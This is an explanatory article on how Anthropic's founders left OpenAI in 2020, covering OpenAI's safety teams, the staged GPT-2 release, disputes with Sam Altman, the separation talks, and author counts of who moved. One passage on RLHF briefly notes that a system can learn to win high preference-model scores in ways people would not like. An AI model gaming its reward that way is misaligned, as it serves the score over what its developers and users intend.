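# Anthropic's founding as a transfer of OpenAI's safety research program

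## What was OpenAI's safety research program before the split?

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, an artificial intelligence company, at the beginning of 2021. It builds the Claude language models and studies how to make such models safe. OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory, started as a nonprofit in late 2015, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman among its founders, and later released ChatGPT. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Daniela Amodei, one of the seven, described the new company as a "focused research bet" by people, most of whom had already worked together. They did much of that earlier work in a few small teams at OpenAI between 2016 and 2020.

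### Language models, feedback and interpretability

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the opening words of a passage, it calculates a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. To write, it picks a likely one, adds it to the passage and repeats. The predictions come from a neural network, a long series of simple calculations whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A model's size is usually measured by how many parameters it has.

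Training is the search for good values of those numbers. The network predicts the next word of some real text, and the training software compares the prediction with the actual next word and shifts the parameters slightly towards values that would have given a better prediction. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word, averaged over a great deal of text. A probability of one in two gives a loss of about 0.69 on that word, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Compute is the amount of calculation that training takes. A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss from a model's size, the amount of training data or the compute.

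Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text of every kind. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that GPT-2 was pretrained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI didn't train GPT-2 specifically to translate or summarize, but web pages contain many examples of both, and the model picked up some skill at each. In the next stage, fine-tuning, developers train the same network further on a smaller, more selective set of data to steer it towards a particular use. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, and could then ask it for a review with a chosen star rating and product category.

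After pretraining, a language model continues text, and the most likely continuation of a question is not always a true or decent answer. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and avoid harm. One tool is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions, receives a score, and gradually learns to favor what scores well. This is easy to set up in a video game, which already has a score, but much harder for helpful answers, because no one knows how to write a rule that scores helpfulness.

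Researchers can use human feedback to train a system when they have no rule for scoring its outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two outputs. Researchers then train a second network, the preference model, to predict those choices, and use its score as the reward. The preference model only approximates human judgment, so a system can learn to get high scores in ways people would not like.

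Interpretability research starts from a network's internals instead of its behavior. Training sets a model's parameters automatically, so even the people who built the model cannot tell from the parameters how it reaches an answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse engineer the network by finding out what its internal parts respond to and how they combine to produce the model's behavior.

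### From two researchers to several teams

Dario Amodei, Daniela's brother, came to OpenAI in the summer of 2016 from Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group. When OpenAI announced his arrival, it introduced him as a main co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on five ways machine-learning systems can behave dangerously without their designers intending it. Amodei had worked on the paper with Chris Olah at Google, so part of the thinking behind OpenAI's safety research began at Google. In *Building Anthropic*, a filmed conversation that Anthropic published years later, one of the founders called the paper "almost a kind of political project". He had spoken to about twenty researchers at Google Brain to win support for it. He thought the choice of problems had not held up well, but that it had mattered to get credible people at several institutions to sign the paper.

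A year after Amodei's arrival, the safety team was still tiny. In July 2017 he told Robert Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that the team consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, that a third person would join in a few weeks, and that OpenAI had about 55 people. Christiano wrote widely read essays on alignment, and OpenAI's *Team update* from early that year listed him among the former interns who had joined full-time. Money for safety was less scarce than staff. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $30 million over three years for OpenAI as a whole. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee the safety and governance work with one other director.

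The team's first experiments had little to do with language. Amodei told Wiblin that he had been excited about Universe, OpenAI software that let a program play thousands of browser games, because he could use it to study failures. He could train a system on one racing game, move it to another, and watch how it went wrong. Christiano, Amodei, the engineer Tom Brown and colleagues at DeepMind also used games and simulated robots in their 2017 paper on learning from human preferences.

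Amodei's job grew well beyond this. In the TWIML AI Podcast's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017), the host gave his title as "Team Lead for Safety Research". By early 2020 journalists were calling him research director, as Inverse did in *OpenAI's idealism was no match for capitalism*. The same article quoted a tweet by Musk, who had left OpenAI in 2018, saying that his confidence in Amodei "for safety is not high". When Amodei resigned in December 2020, OpenAI (2020) gave his title as VP of Research and said that he had set the laboratory's research direction jointly with co-founder Ilya Sutskever. His name on a project from his last years there is therefore poor evidence that it was a safety project.

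By May 2020, OpenAI had several safety teams. The fullest account of them from before the split is an interview published that month, *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Hernandez, a researcher at OpenAI, described the teams one by one. Christiano led Reflection, which worked on human feedback and on the long-term problem of getting AI systems to do what people really want. Clarity worked on interpretability, which Olah led at OpenAI after moving from Google Brain. It had just released Microscope, a collection of images for every layer of several well-known neural networks, which anyone could use to look up what a given neuron responds to. Another team studied safe exploration, such as how a cleaning robot can learn its way around a house without breaking the vases.

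Hernandez belonged to Foresight, the group behind the scaling studies. He described its members as mostly former physicists who wanted to understand machine learning, while others in the field wanted to set records. The group found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown about 300,000-fold since 2012. In another Foresight study, Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and Amodei examined how many computers can usefully share one training run. Each training step adjusts the model using a sample of examples. When different examples would change the model in different ways, a larger sample gives a better step, so extra machines are useful. They found that a quantity called the gradient noise scale measures this variation and predicts the useful number of machines. It was far higher for a complex video game than for recognizing handwritten digits. The group's 2020 paper on scaling laws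 for language models came from the same interest in measurement.

Jack Clark ran policy. He had been a technology reporter at Bloomberg, and OpenAI hired him in August 2016 as Strategy and Communications Director, with policy as one of his duties. He still had that title when he testified to a House of Representatives subcommittee in April 2018. Clark (2018), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, explained AI safety to the members as the study of how to keep increasingly powerful systems predictable and interpretable as they act with more autonomy. He was Policy Director by February 2019 and, in Hernandez's words of May 2020, Head of Policy. (The hosts of Gradient Dissent's *Building trustworthy AI systems and combating potential malicious use* (2020) were still using the old title that April, perhaps from an out-of-date biography.)

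OpenAI's policy and Foresight teams both worked on measuring AI progress. Clark had asked Congress to fund such measurement, and Hernandez said that his team, Foresight, tried to produce good examples of it in the hope that governments would take it up. He also said that safety researchers answered the policy staff's technical questions. Daniela Amodei, who had come from the payments company Stripe, also worked across research and policy as a manager. In the conversation that Anthropic published, she recalled running technical teams, including "the scaling org", and working with the language team, with Olah and on policy.

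### Did the scaling work belong to safety?

One of the founders said in the same conversation that "the scaling work was done as part of the safety team" that Dario Amodei had started. The founder's reason was that forecasts of AI progress would help get safety, and the people working on it, taken seriously. The founder was recalling this years later and had an interest in how the story sounds.

Evidence from the time supports the claim that OpenAI's study of scaling was part of its safety program. In May 2020, more than half a year before the resignations, Koehler introduced Foresight as "one of the safety teams". The evidence that building the large models was also part of the program is weaker. In May 2019 OpenAI announced that its "language, safety, and policy teams" would attend a conference, which suggests that the people who trained language models had their own team. The first two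 people named on the GPT-2 announcement, Alec Radford and Jeffrey Wu, did not go on to found Anthropic. When OpenAI announced Amodei's departure, it credited him with "collaborating with the team" on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Most likely, the study of scaling belonged to the safety program, while safety staff and the rest of the laboratory built the large models together.

### The staged release of GPT-2

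GPT-2 was the first large project that many of Anthropic's future founders worked on together. It had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT, and could write several paragraphs of coherent prose on subjects common in its training data. One founder remembered using it to write fake news articles and messaging Dario Amodei that it actually worked and might have huge policy implications.

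On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but declined to release the full model. It warned of misleading news articles, impersonation, and the mass production of abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's parameters. Seven people from different parts of the organization wrote the announcement. Radford, Wu and Sutskever were researchers, Clark and Miles Brundage worked on policy, and the other two were Dario and Daniela Amodei. Amanda Askell, then working on policy, and Hernandez of Foresight helped write the update in May.

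Clark, Askell and Brundage explained the decision the same day in 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. Brundage pointed out that laboratories had withheld results before. OpenAI's new step was to publicly give possible misuse as the reason and invite debate about it. Clark compared OpenAI to a lawn mower company that opens its advertising by telling people that its mower leaks a little oil.

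In its May update, OpenAI named the policy "staged release" and described how it worked. A developer releases a family of models from smallest to largest, pausing after each one so that people can study it. OpenAI released a version with 345 million parameters that month (it later gave the figure as 355 million) and let selected partners examine the larger ones. In August it released a version with 774 million. By then it could cite outside research from Cornell University, where 72% of one group of readers had judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had first selected the better GPT-2 samples.

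OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November, as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) confirms. OpenAI reported two findings from partners that were relevant to the release. In another Cornell survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million version's 6.72, so the full model would add little to GPT-2's ability to deceive readers. More worryingly, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the staff thought that rate was too low for anyone to rely on the detector alone.

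The delay did little to keep the technology out of other hands. OpenAI had conceded in February that others could reproduce the work. By August it had talked to more than five groups that had done so, and the chip maker NVIDIA had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, which is equally consistent with the precaution having worked and with the staff having overestimated the danger. Other developers copied the project's release procedure, and the research, safety and policy staff involved got used to working together. One of Anthropic's founders dated their collaboration from the project.

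### Main papers, 2016 to 2020

- June 2016: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which Amodei, Olah, Christiano and colleagues set out five practical research problems.
- June 2017: *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which OpenAI and DeepMind researchers trained game-playing systems and simulated robots on human comparisons.
- February 2018: *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on misuse that OpenAI's policy staff wrote with many outside researchers.
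- December 2018: *How AI Training Scales*, on the gradient noise scale.
- February 2019: *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper on GPT-2.
- September 2019: *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, which brought human feedback to language models.
- January 2020: *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, on how loss falls with model size, data and compute.
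- March 2020: *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits*, the opening article of the interpretability team's Circuits series.
- May 2020: *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters.
- September 2020: *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, in which the Reflection team applied RLHF to summaries.

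## Who left OpenAI in 2020 and early 2021, and why?

Seven people resigned from OpenAI together in December 2020 and later founded Anthropic: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown.

Other counts are larger because they include staff who were not founders. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, in a 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report that To Vima republished, wrote that the two Amodeis and "nearly a dozen other employees" had left within weeks of the final talks, which makes about thirteen people. Harvey (2026) rounded "nearly a dozen" up to a dozen in *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry*. Accounts that give eleven also include departing staff. Interviewers often introduce Ben Mann, an engineer who had worked on GPT-3, as a co-founder, but he isn't one of the seven.

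Much of what the public knows about the quarrels behind the departure came out in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares and had reason to care how the story was told. Hagey and Jin interviewed current and former employees of both companies. Kevin Roose interviewed more than 150 people and obtained internal emails and chat messages for a book, *The AGI Chronicles*, and told part of the story in *The Atlantic* that September. Two Chinese summaries of his article, Long Yue's *A Rupture That Changed AI* (2026) and QbitAI's *Altman and Dario's Falling-Out* (2026), agree on the outline but differ on some details. Many of these reporters' sources are unnamed, and many had taken a side.

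### Money and authority, 2017 to 2019

Amodei's first bad year at OpenAI was 2017. Universe, the game-playing software, was struggling. Musk, who was then providing most of the funding, asked his fellow co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever for a spreadsheet listing each employee's contributions. Hagey and Jin reported that between 10% and 20% of the 60 employees then lost their jobs, including one person who later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei thought the firings were needlessly cruel.

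That autumn he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise on policy and ethics. Hedley gave the executives a presentation on how OpenAI might coordinate the other AI laboratories, and eventually governments, to prevent an arms race. Brockman saw this as a way to raise money. OpenAI's declared aim was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and governments might pay for it. In Hagey and Jin's account, Brockman proposed selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, including Russia and China. Amodei considered this close to treason and thought about quitting.

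Roose's sources remembered the scheme, which insiders called the Countries Plan, somewhat differently. According to Long, Brockman and Sutskever imagined an auction in which governments would bid for rights to OpenAI's future technology. They reasoned that governments would eventually take AGI from any private company, so OpenAI might as well be paid for it. In December 2017 Amodei emailed them and other executives to object that the plan could speed up an arms race and lead to human rights abuses, and that OpenAI would lose its moral legitimacy. QbitAI adds that the idea began as a consortium of countries that would develop AGI jointly, and only later became a contest for priority access. OpenAI told *The Atlantic* that it had briefly considered becoming an international project and had never considered selling AGI to any country. These accounts may describe different stages of the same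 discussion. OpenAI dropped the plan once Microsoft offered money.

Musk left in early 2018 and Sam Altman took charge. Amodei and Altman agreed that the staff had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever after the firings. Amodei said he would stay if neither of them ran the laboratory, and Altman promised that neither would. Amodei then learned from Brockman that Altman had also told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire Altman if he did a bad job. Amodei thought this undid the promise Altman had made to him.

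The next fight was over the language models. After Alec Radford's research had started the GPT series, Brockman wanted to join the work. Amodei, by then research director, was determined to keep him out, and Daniela Amodei, who led the language project with Radford, told Brockman no. When Altman asked her to find a way to include him, she offered to resign as the project's head rather than accept him. Her brother then gave a staff meeting his reasons for keeping Brockman out, including that Radford didn't want to work with him. Hagey and Jin wrote that Radford was mortified and felt the executives were using him in their own fight. Altman and Brockman gave in. In this account, the executives were fighting over who would run what had become OpenAI's most promising research, not over how to build the models or make them safe.

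A more substantive disagreement arose over Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had made an unusual promise to stop competing with any other safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The likeliest way to help would be to let that project acquire OpenAI, so Amodei wanted the contract to say that Microsoft couldn't veto such an acquisition. Altman told him that Microsoft had refused. According to Long, Amodei came to believe that Altman had either given up the clause to close the deal or never raised it, and had then lied to him. QbitAI reports that Altman says he doesn't remember the dispute.

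Amodei's safety team held up Microsoft's investment for several months, according to a profile in *The Information* that the Chinese site Ifeng (2026) translated. The team worried that GPT-3, which OpenAI had not yet begun to train, might turn out to be AGI.

By the end of 2019, Amodei was thinking about leaving OpenAI despite a promotion. Altman told the board in November that Amodei would become vice president of research, report directly to him and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei had agreed not to disparage projects that others believed in and he didn't. But he had also written to colleagues that year that OpenAI's progress on safety might be temporary, because commercial pressure could override it. He considered moving to DeepMind, while Kaplan suggested that the people who cared most about safety start their own company.

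### The break in 2020

The truce between Altman and Amodei lasted a few months. Early in 2020 Altman called Amodei and his sister Daniela into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board complaints about him. He said another executive had told him this. Daniela fetched the executive, who knew nothing about it, and Altman then denied having made the claim. The siblings began to shout. Altman told the *New Yorker* in 2026 that he remembered the meeting differently and had accused them only of "political behavior". By March, relations were so bad that Altman asked the senior staff to review one another in writing. Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of inventing bureaucratic procedures to get her own way, and she answered him point by point.

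They began to argue about GPT-3 as well. OpenAI was preparing to sell access to the model, and Amodei, who was worried about misuse, asked Altman which customers it had approved for the private test. Altman sent a list, but Amodei later said he had found a longer one that Altman hadn't mentioned. In another incident, Altman met the rapper Kanye West, who was behaving erratically in public at the time, and offered him a place in the test, but Clark put a stop to it.

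Amodei's circle was meanwhile separating itself from the rest of OpenAI. According to *The Information*'s profile, Amodei had pushed for reviews of whether research was too dangerous to share, when OpenAI still encouraged its staff to publish. He also closed off much of his team's code and many of its Slack channels to other employees. He liked to write memos on a computer with no network connection and hand them out on paper. Other staff found the group hard to argue with. One former colleague told Roose that Amodei would declare a course of action morally right on grounds of safety, which ended any discussion and infuriated the teams that didn't work on safety.

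In 2020 the seven future founders opened a secret Slack channel named BATNA, a business-school abbreviation for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". They used it to discuss which researchers to bring, where to find money and how many processors they would need. According to Hagey and Jin, Altman visited Amodei at home and asked him to stay, and Amodei answered that he would have to report directly to the board and couldn't work with Brockman. Roose reported a further condition, that Amodei's safety team be able to veto the release of any new product. OpenAI didn't accept the veto. Long writes that Amodei expected Altman to refuse most of his requests and hoped to push him into a compromise.

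Amodei announced the resignations at a company-wide video meeting in December. Clark typed "I love you all" into the chat, and moments later OpenAI cut the seven off from the meeting, their email and their laptops. In a public statement dated 29 December, OpenAI thanked Amodei for his work and said that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a new project that would probably focus more on research and less on products. OpenAI gave no other reason for the departure. It also said that it was reorganizing to bring research, product and safety closer together. Altman wished the founders well and said he looked forward to working with them for years to come.

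### What the founders and others have said about the motive

The founders' early explanation was about research. In the Future of Life Institute interview of March 2022, Daniela Amodei spoke of a "focused research bet", which her brother Dario described as "scaling plus safety". He meant that larger models were a big part of the way to AGI, and that safety research should start from that premise. He said the group had already been making this bet at OpenAI and eventually decided it would be better to have an organization devoted entirely to it. This explains what the founders wanted to do next, but it doesn't really explain why they couldn't do it at OpenAI, where Dario was already helping to set the research direction.

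His private explanation was much blunter. He wrote in his notes, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself," a line the *New Yorker* quoted and Tech Brew repeated. In Roose's account, Amodei thought Altman two-faced and manipulative, and Brockman reckless and hungry for power. In 2026, after OpenAI agreed to do classified work for the Pentagon, Amodei told his staff on Slack that the facts suggested "a pattern of behavior that I've seen often from Sam Altman". By then Altman was his chief competitor, so the Slack message is poor evidence of what he thought in 2020. The notes are better evidence, because Roose found that Amodei was still at OpenAI when he began recording the times he felt misled.

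In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao ties this distrust to concerns about safety. Amodei and his co-founders took seriously the possibility that AI could devastate civilization, and thought that OpenAI's leaders did not. Altman hadn't been open about the Microsoft deal, and he seemed to Amodei to tell people whatever would win their agreement. Amodei saw these habits as a danger to humanity because he believed Altman might one day control AGI.

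Other accounts give OpenAI's commercial turn as the main reason. Roose reported that Amodei disliked it and thought it contrary to OpenAI's original promise to work free from financial pressure. Hao describes wider resentment among people worried about AI risk, who had watched OpenAI turn scaling laws, RLHF and other work begun for safety into products. But in a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei said it was false that the group had left over the Microsoft deal or because they opposed commercialization. He said that he had helped to commercialize GPT-3 himself and that the disagreement was about how to do such things. His conduct in 2019 fits this reasonably well. As far as the reporting shows, he wanted a safeguard written into the Microsoft contract and didn't ask OpenAI to refuse the money.

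People at OpenAI have a less flattering theory, that the Amodeis wanted power and used safety to get it. Some evidence fits this theory. Several of Dario Amodei's complaints were about credit and status. He was angry in 2018 when he learned that Brockman and Altman were going to meet Barack Obama without him, and annoyed when Brockman went on a podcast to discuss the company's charter, because Amodei felt he had contributed more to it. A safety team with a veto over products would also have made its leader one of the most powerful people in the company.

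These motives are hard to separate, perhaps even for the participants. The best guide is probably the conditions Amodei set for staying, since they show what would have had to change. The reported conditions all concern authority: whom he reported to, whether Brockman was involved, and who could stop a release. None required a different kind of research. Harvey describes the split as a dispute between a man who wanted to build AI quickly and safely and another who put speed and market dominance first, which simplifies the reporting Harvey was summarizing. Amodei had spent years arguing for larger models, and his team had built them, but he didn't trust the people who would decide what to do with the next one.

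These accounts bear on how much of the safety program moved, because none of them describes OpenAI stopping the group from studying scaling, human feedback or the insides of neural networks. OpenAI had not rejected the founders' research program. They could continue the same work, and most of them had no scientific reason to change it.

### The separation talks

Both sides called the negotiations "the divorce". Daniela Amodei, working with lawyers, led them for the departing group. The two sides had to settle how many employees the new company could take, how long the companies would then refrain from recruiting from each other, whether the departing group could take any internal research, and what each side could say publicly about the other.

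The Chinese summaries agree that OpenAI gave the founders a few weeks to invite colleagues to join them, after which they had to stop recruiting from OpenAI for a year. QbitAI describes the one-year restriction as a ban on Anthropic approaching OpenAI's employees, while Long calls it a promise not to poach, given in exchange for the initial few weeks. Neither mentions a maximum number of people, so the limit seems to have been on time. This would have favored colleagues who already knew the founders well and could decide quickly.

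There is less evidence about research materials. Long reports that the founders could take some internal research documents but doesn't say which. QbitAI says only that the two sides discussed the subject. Neither company has published the agreement, and the two summaries of it do not indicate that code or trained models changed hands. Long writes that the founders had no processors and no data when they held their first video call, a few hours after OpenAI had locked their laptops. They had their experience, OpenAI's published papers, and perhaps some internal documents, but they would have to write the software and train the models again.

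Long also reports that the two sides promised not to disparage each other. If that is right, the early public statements deserve less weight, because neither side was free to say anything harsher when OpenAI gave its warm farewell and the founders talked of a research bet. The founders' silence about Altman in those years would also not be evidence that they trusted him.

### Why a company, and how it began

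Olah has recalled arguing for a nonprofit, rather than a company, that would do only safety research. With no products to sell or investors to satisfy, it would have avoided the commercial pressure that Amodei had complained about at OpenAI, but it would have had to rely on donations and probably on other laboratories' models.

The founders' approach to safety research required access to large models, which very few organizations had in 2021. Daniela Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that models of different sizes have different safety problems. A small model asked the same question several times may become incoherent, while a larger one may give a false answer that is much harder to catch. Her brother Dario compared large models to a company's computing cluster, because they were part of the equipment the real work needed. Training them was expensive and would become more so. Anthropic's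 founding plan that year put the cost of building AGI at about $10 billion, more than any charity was likely to give. OpenAI had faced the same problem in 2019, when it set up a for-profit arm to attract investors.

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that distinguished "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling useful products, from "public-good" companies, which do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He classed OpenAI as a market company. He wrote that the ideal mixture was 75% public good and 25% market. The founders registered Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, which can make profits for its shareholders but whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. This legally allowed them to put safety ahead of profit, but it left the people in charge to decide how to balance the two.

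The company started work in early 2021, in the middle of the pandemic. Few people could get a vaccine yet, so the founders met in back gardens, in masks and six feet apart. They first wanted to call the company Sparrow Systems, after a fable at the start of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. In the fable, a flock of sparrows sets out to find an owl to help them before working out how to control one. Someone else already owned the web address, so they settled on Anthropic. They planned a laboratory of about 50 people.

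On 28 May 2021 Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had supported research on AI risk for years, led the round. The other investors included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, former Google head Eric Schmidt, James McClave, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a foundation. Some of this money came from people with close ties to OpenAI's safety work. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, were the main donors behind Open Philanthropy, which had recommended the $30 million grant to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's head, Karnofsky, was married to Daniela Amodei. Anthropic's first round was about four times as large as the OpenAI grant, and a little over 1% of what Dario Amodei thought AGI would cost.

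## Which researchers moved, and what did OpenAI keep?

Forty-eight people, a few of them at other institutions, wrote OpenAI's main papers on human feedback, scaling and interpretability. Nine of them were at Anthropic by the end of 2021, and eight of those nine had worked on scaling. The count includes no papers on constitution-based training because Anthropic introduced that method in 2022.

The count covers seven publications. Three are on human feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train AI systems to play games and control simulated robots. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to language models, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it to improve summaries. Two are on scaling. *Scaling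 Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured how loss falls as models grow, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3. The two on interpretability are the Circuits thread, a series of short articles in the online journal Distill, and *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), a later study of an image model.

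Anthropic's first alignment paper was *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., December 2021). All 22 of its authors are listed under Anthropic. In the table, a researcher credited on an OpenAI paper counts as having moved if they are also one of those 22.

| Line of work | Publication | Authors | At Anthropic by end of 2021 | Who |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | 6 | 2 | Brown, Dario Amodei |
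| Human feedback | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | 8 | 2 | Brown, Dario Amodei |
| Human feedback | Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 9 | 1 | Dario Amodei |
| Scaling | Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 10 | 5 | Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan, Brown, Dario Amodei |
| Scaling | Brown and colleagues, 2020 | 31 | 8 | The same five, with Mann, Askell and Clark |
| Interpretability | Circuits thread, from 2020 | 9 | 1 | Olah |
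| Interpretability | Goh and colleagues, 2021 | 8 | 1 | Olah |

The rule misses anyone who worked at Anthropic but not on that paper, such as Daniela Amodei, but it probably misses none of the 48. Anthropic's next large alignment paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai, Jones and colleagues (April 2022), had the same 22 authors and nine more, none of whom had written any of the seven OpenAI publications.

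### Did the scaling researchers move in larger numbers?

Scaling authors moved to Anthropic at a higher rate than human-feedback authors, though the size of the difference depends on whom one compares. Counting each person once, since many wrote more than one of the papers, eight of 31 scaling authors moved, or about a quarter, and two of 14 human-feedback authors, or one in seven. Three of those 14 worked at DeepMind in 2017, so OpenAI could not have lost them. Without them the human-feedback figure is two of 11, which isn't far below the scaling figure.

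The difference is much clearer among the people who did the daily work. In a footnote, Stiennon and colleagues describe the summary project as the joint work of OpenAI's Reflection team and mark seven of the nine authors as members. None of the seven moved to Anthropic. Dario Amodei did, but he was one of the two authors outside the team. He and Brown were the only human-feedback authors who moved, and both had also co-written the two scaling papers.

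"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" lists each author's contribution. Kaplan and McCandlish led the research, Tom Henighan ran experiments on an older type of network, and Amodei gave guidance throughout. All four moved to Anthropic. Of the other six, who wrote the fast training code or prepared the text, only Brown moved, so OpenAI kept most of the study's engineers.

Sixteen people wrote the scaling-law paper, belonged to Reflection, or, in Jeffrey Wu's case, did both. Five of them moved to Anthropic, none from Reflection. If the five had been chosen at random, the chance of including none of Reflection's seven members would have been about 3%. That figure deserves only modest weight because people who work together tend to leave together. The founders had a few weeks to invite colleagues and would naturally have first asked the people they worked with every day. Reflection's leader,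 Paul Christiano, was leaving for a project of his own.

OpenAI also kept most of the people who had built GPT-3. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, July 2021) presented Codex, a version of GPT fine-tuned to write programs. Its author list places Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei and the engineer Nicholas Joseph under Anthropic, with a note that they had done the work while at OpenAI. Of the 23 GPT-3 authors who did not go to Anthropic, ten appear under OpenAI, including Alec Radford, Ilya Sutskever and Scott Gray. The others may have stayed too, since not everyone at OpenAI worked on Codex.

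Olah, who led OpenAI's interpretability team, moved to Anthropic, but his team stayed. *Zoom In*, the article by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues that opened the Circuits thread, had listed OpenAI as his employer. When Goh and colleagues published their study of the image model in March 2021, five of its eight authors were at OpenAI, and the article listed no employer for Olah, whose new company had not yet been announced. OpenAI kept Gabriel Goh, who, according to the study's contribution notes, had led the research and built many of the tools. It also kept Michael Petrov, who had helped find the first of the neurons and done much of the engineering, and Nick Cammarata, who had studied the neurons that respond to emotions. According to the same notes, Olah had mentored every member of the team and shaped the article as a whole.

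Author lists are a crude measure of individual contributions. On the GPT-3 paper, someone who ran the project and someone who helped with one part each count as one name. Daniela Amodei managed several of the teams but wrote none of the seven publications. The lists also can't show why anyone stayed at OpenAI. A researcher may have turned Anthropic down, never been invited, or wanted to finish a project.

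Anthropic could take up human feedback without hiring anyone from Reflection, because Ziegler and colleagues had released code for training a preference model and fine-tuning a language model against it. Stiennon and colleagues had also released more than 64,000 human comparisons of summaries, and Anthropic's staff tested their own preference models on this data in 2021. Anthropic also had Amodei and Brown, who knew the work well.

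### How many of Anthropic's first authors came from OpenAI?

Anthropic's first alignment paper had 22 authors, at least 13 of whom had spent time at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, Brown, Clark, Kaplan, McCandlish and Olah were founders of Anthropic. Askell, Mann and Henighan had worked on GPT-3, Joseph had worked on Codex, and Danny Hernandez had been on the Foresight team.

The last two of the 13 had weaker ties to OpenAI. Catherine Olsson was a research engineer who had worked at OpenAI and Google Brain, according to *Catherine Olsson ’08* (Collins, 2020). She had left OpenAI well before the split, since *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research* (Levine, 2019) lists her among Open Philanthropy's recent hires in April 2019. Kamal Ndousse was at OpenAI in 2020 on its scholars and fellowship programs, which are temporary positions for people entering the field.

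That leaves 11 of the 22 who came from OpenAI's regular staff. Daniela Amodei brings the total to 12, close to the about 13 departures that Hagey and Jin reported.

The other nine authors appear on none of the OpenAI papers counted here, and they did a large share of the research. Askell and colleagues named six core research contributors. Only Askell and Mann had come from OpenAI; the other four were Yuntao Bai, Anna Chen, Dawn Drain and Deep Ganguli. The April 2022 paper, Anthropic's first full-scale use of RLHF, lists Bai, Andy Jones and Ndousse first. Former OpenAI staff made up most of Anthropic's leadership, but people new to the method did much of its human-feedback research.

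### Where Christiano, Irving and Ziegler went

Three of the researchers most closely associated with human feedback at OpenAI left without joining Anthropic, including Geoffrey Irving and Daniel Ziegler. Irving, a co-author of the 2019 paper, went to DeepMind in October 2019, more than a year before the split, and took a memo arguing for larger language models with him. Ziegler went to Redwood Research, a small nonprofit that studies alignment.

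Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit. He later served as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors to the company's board. More recently he joined the board and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. His career shows that the people who left OpenAI over these years were not all part of one group and did not all go to Anthropic.

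### InstructGPT

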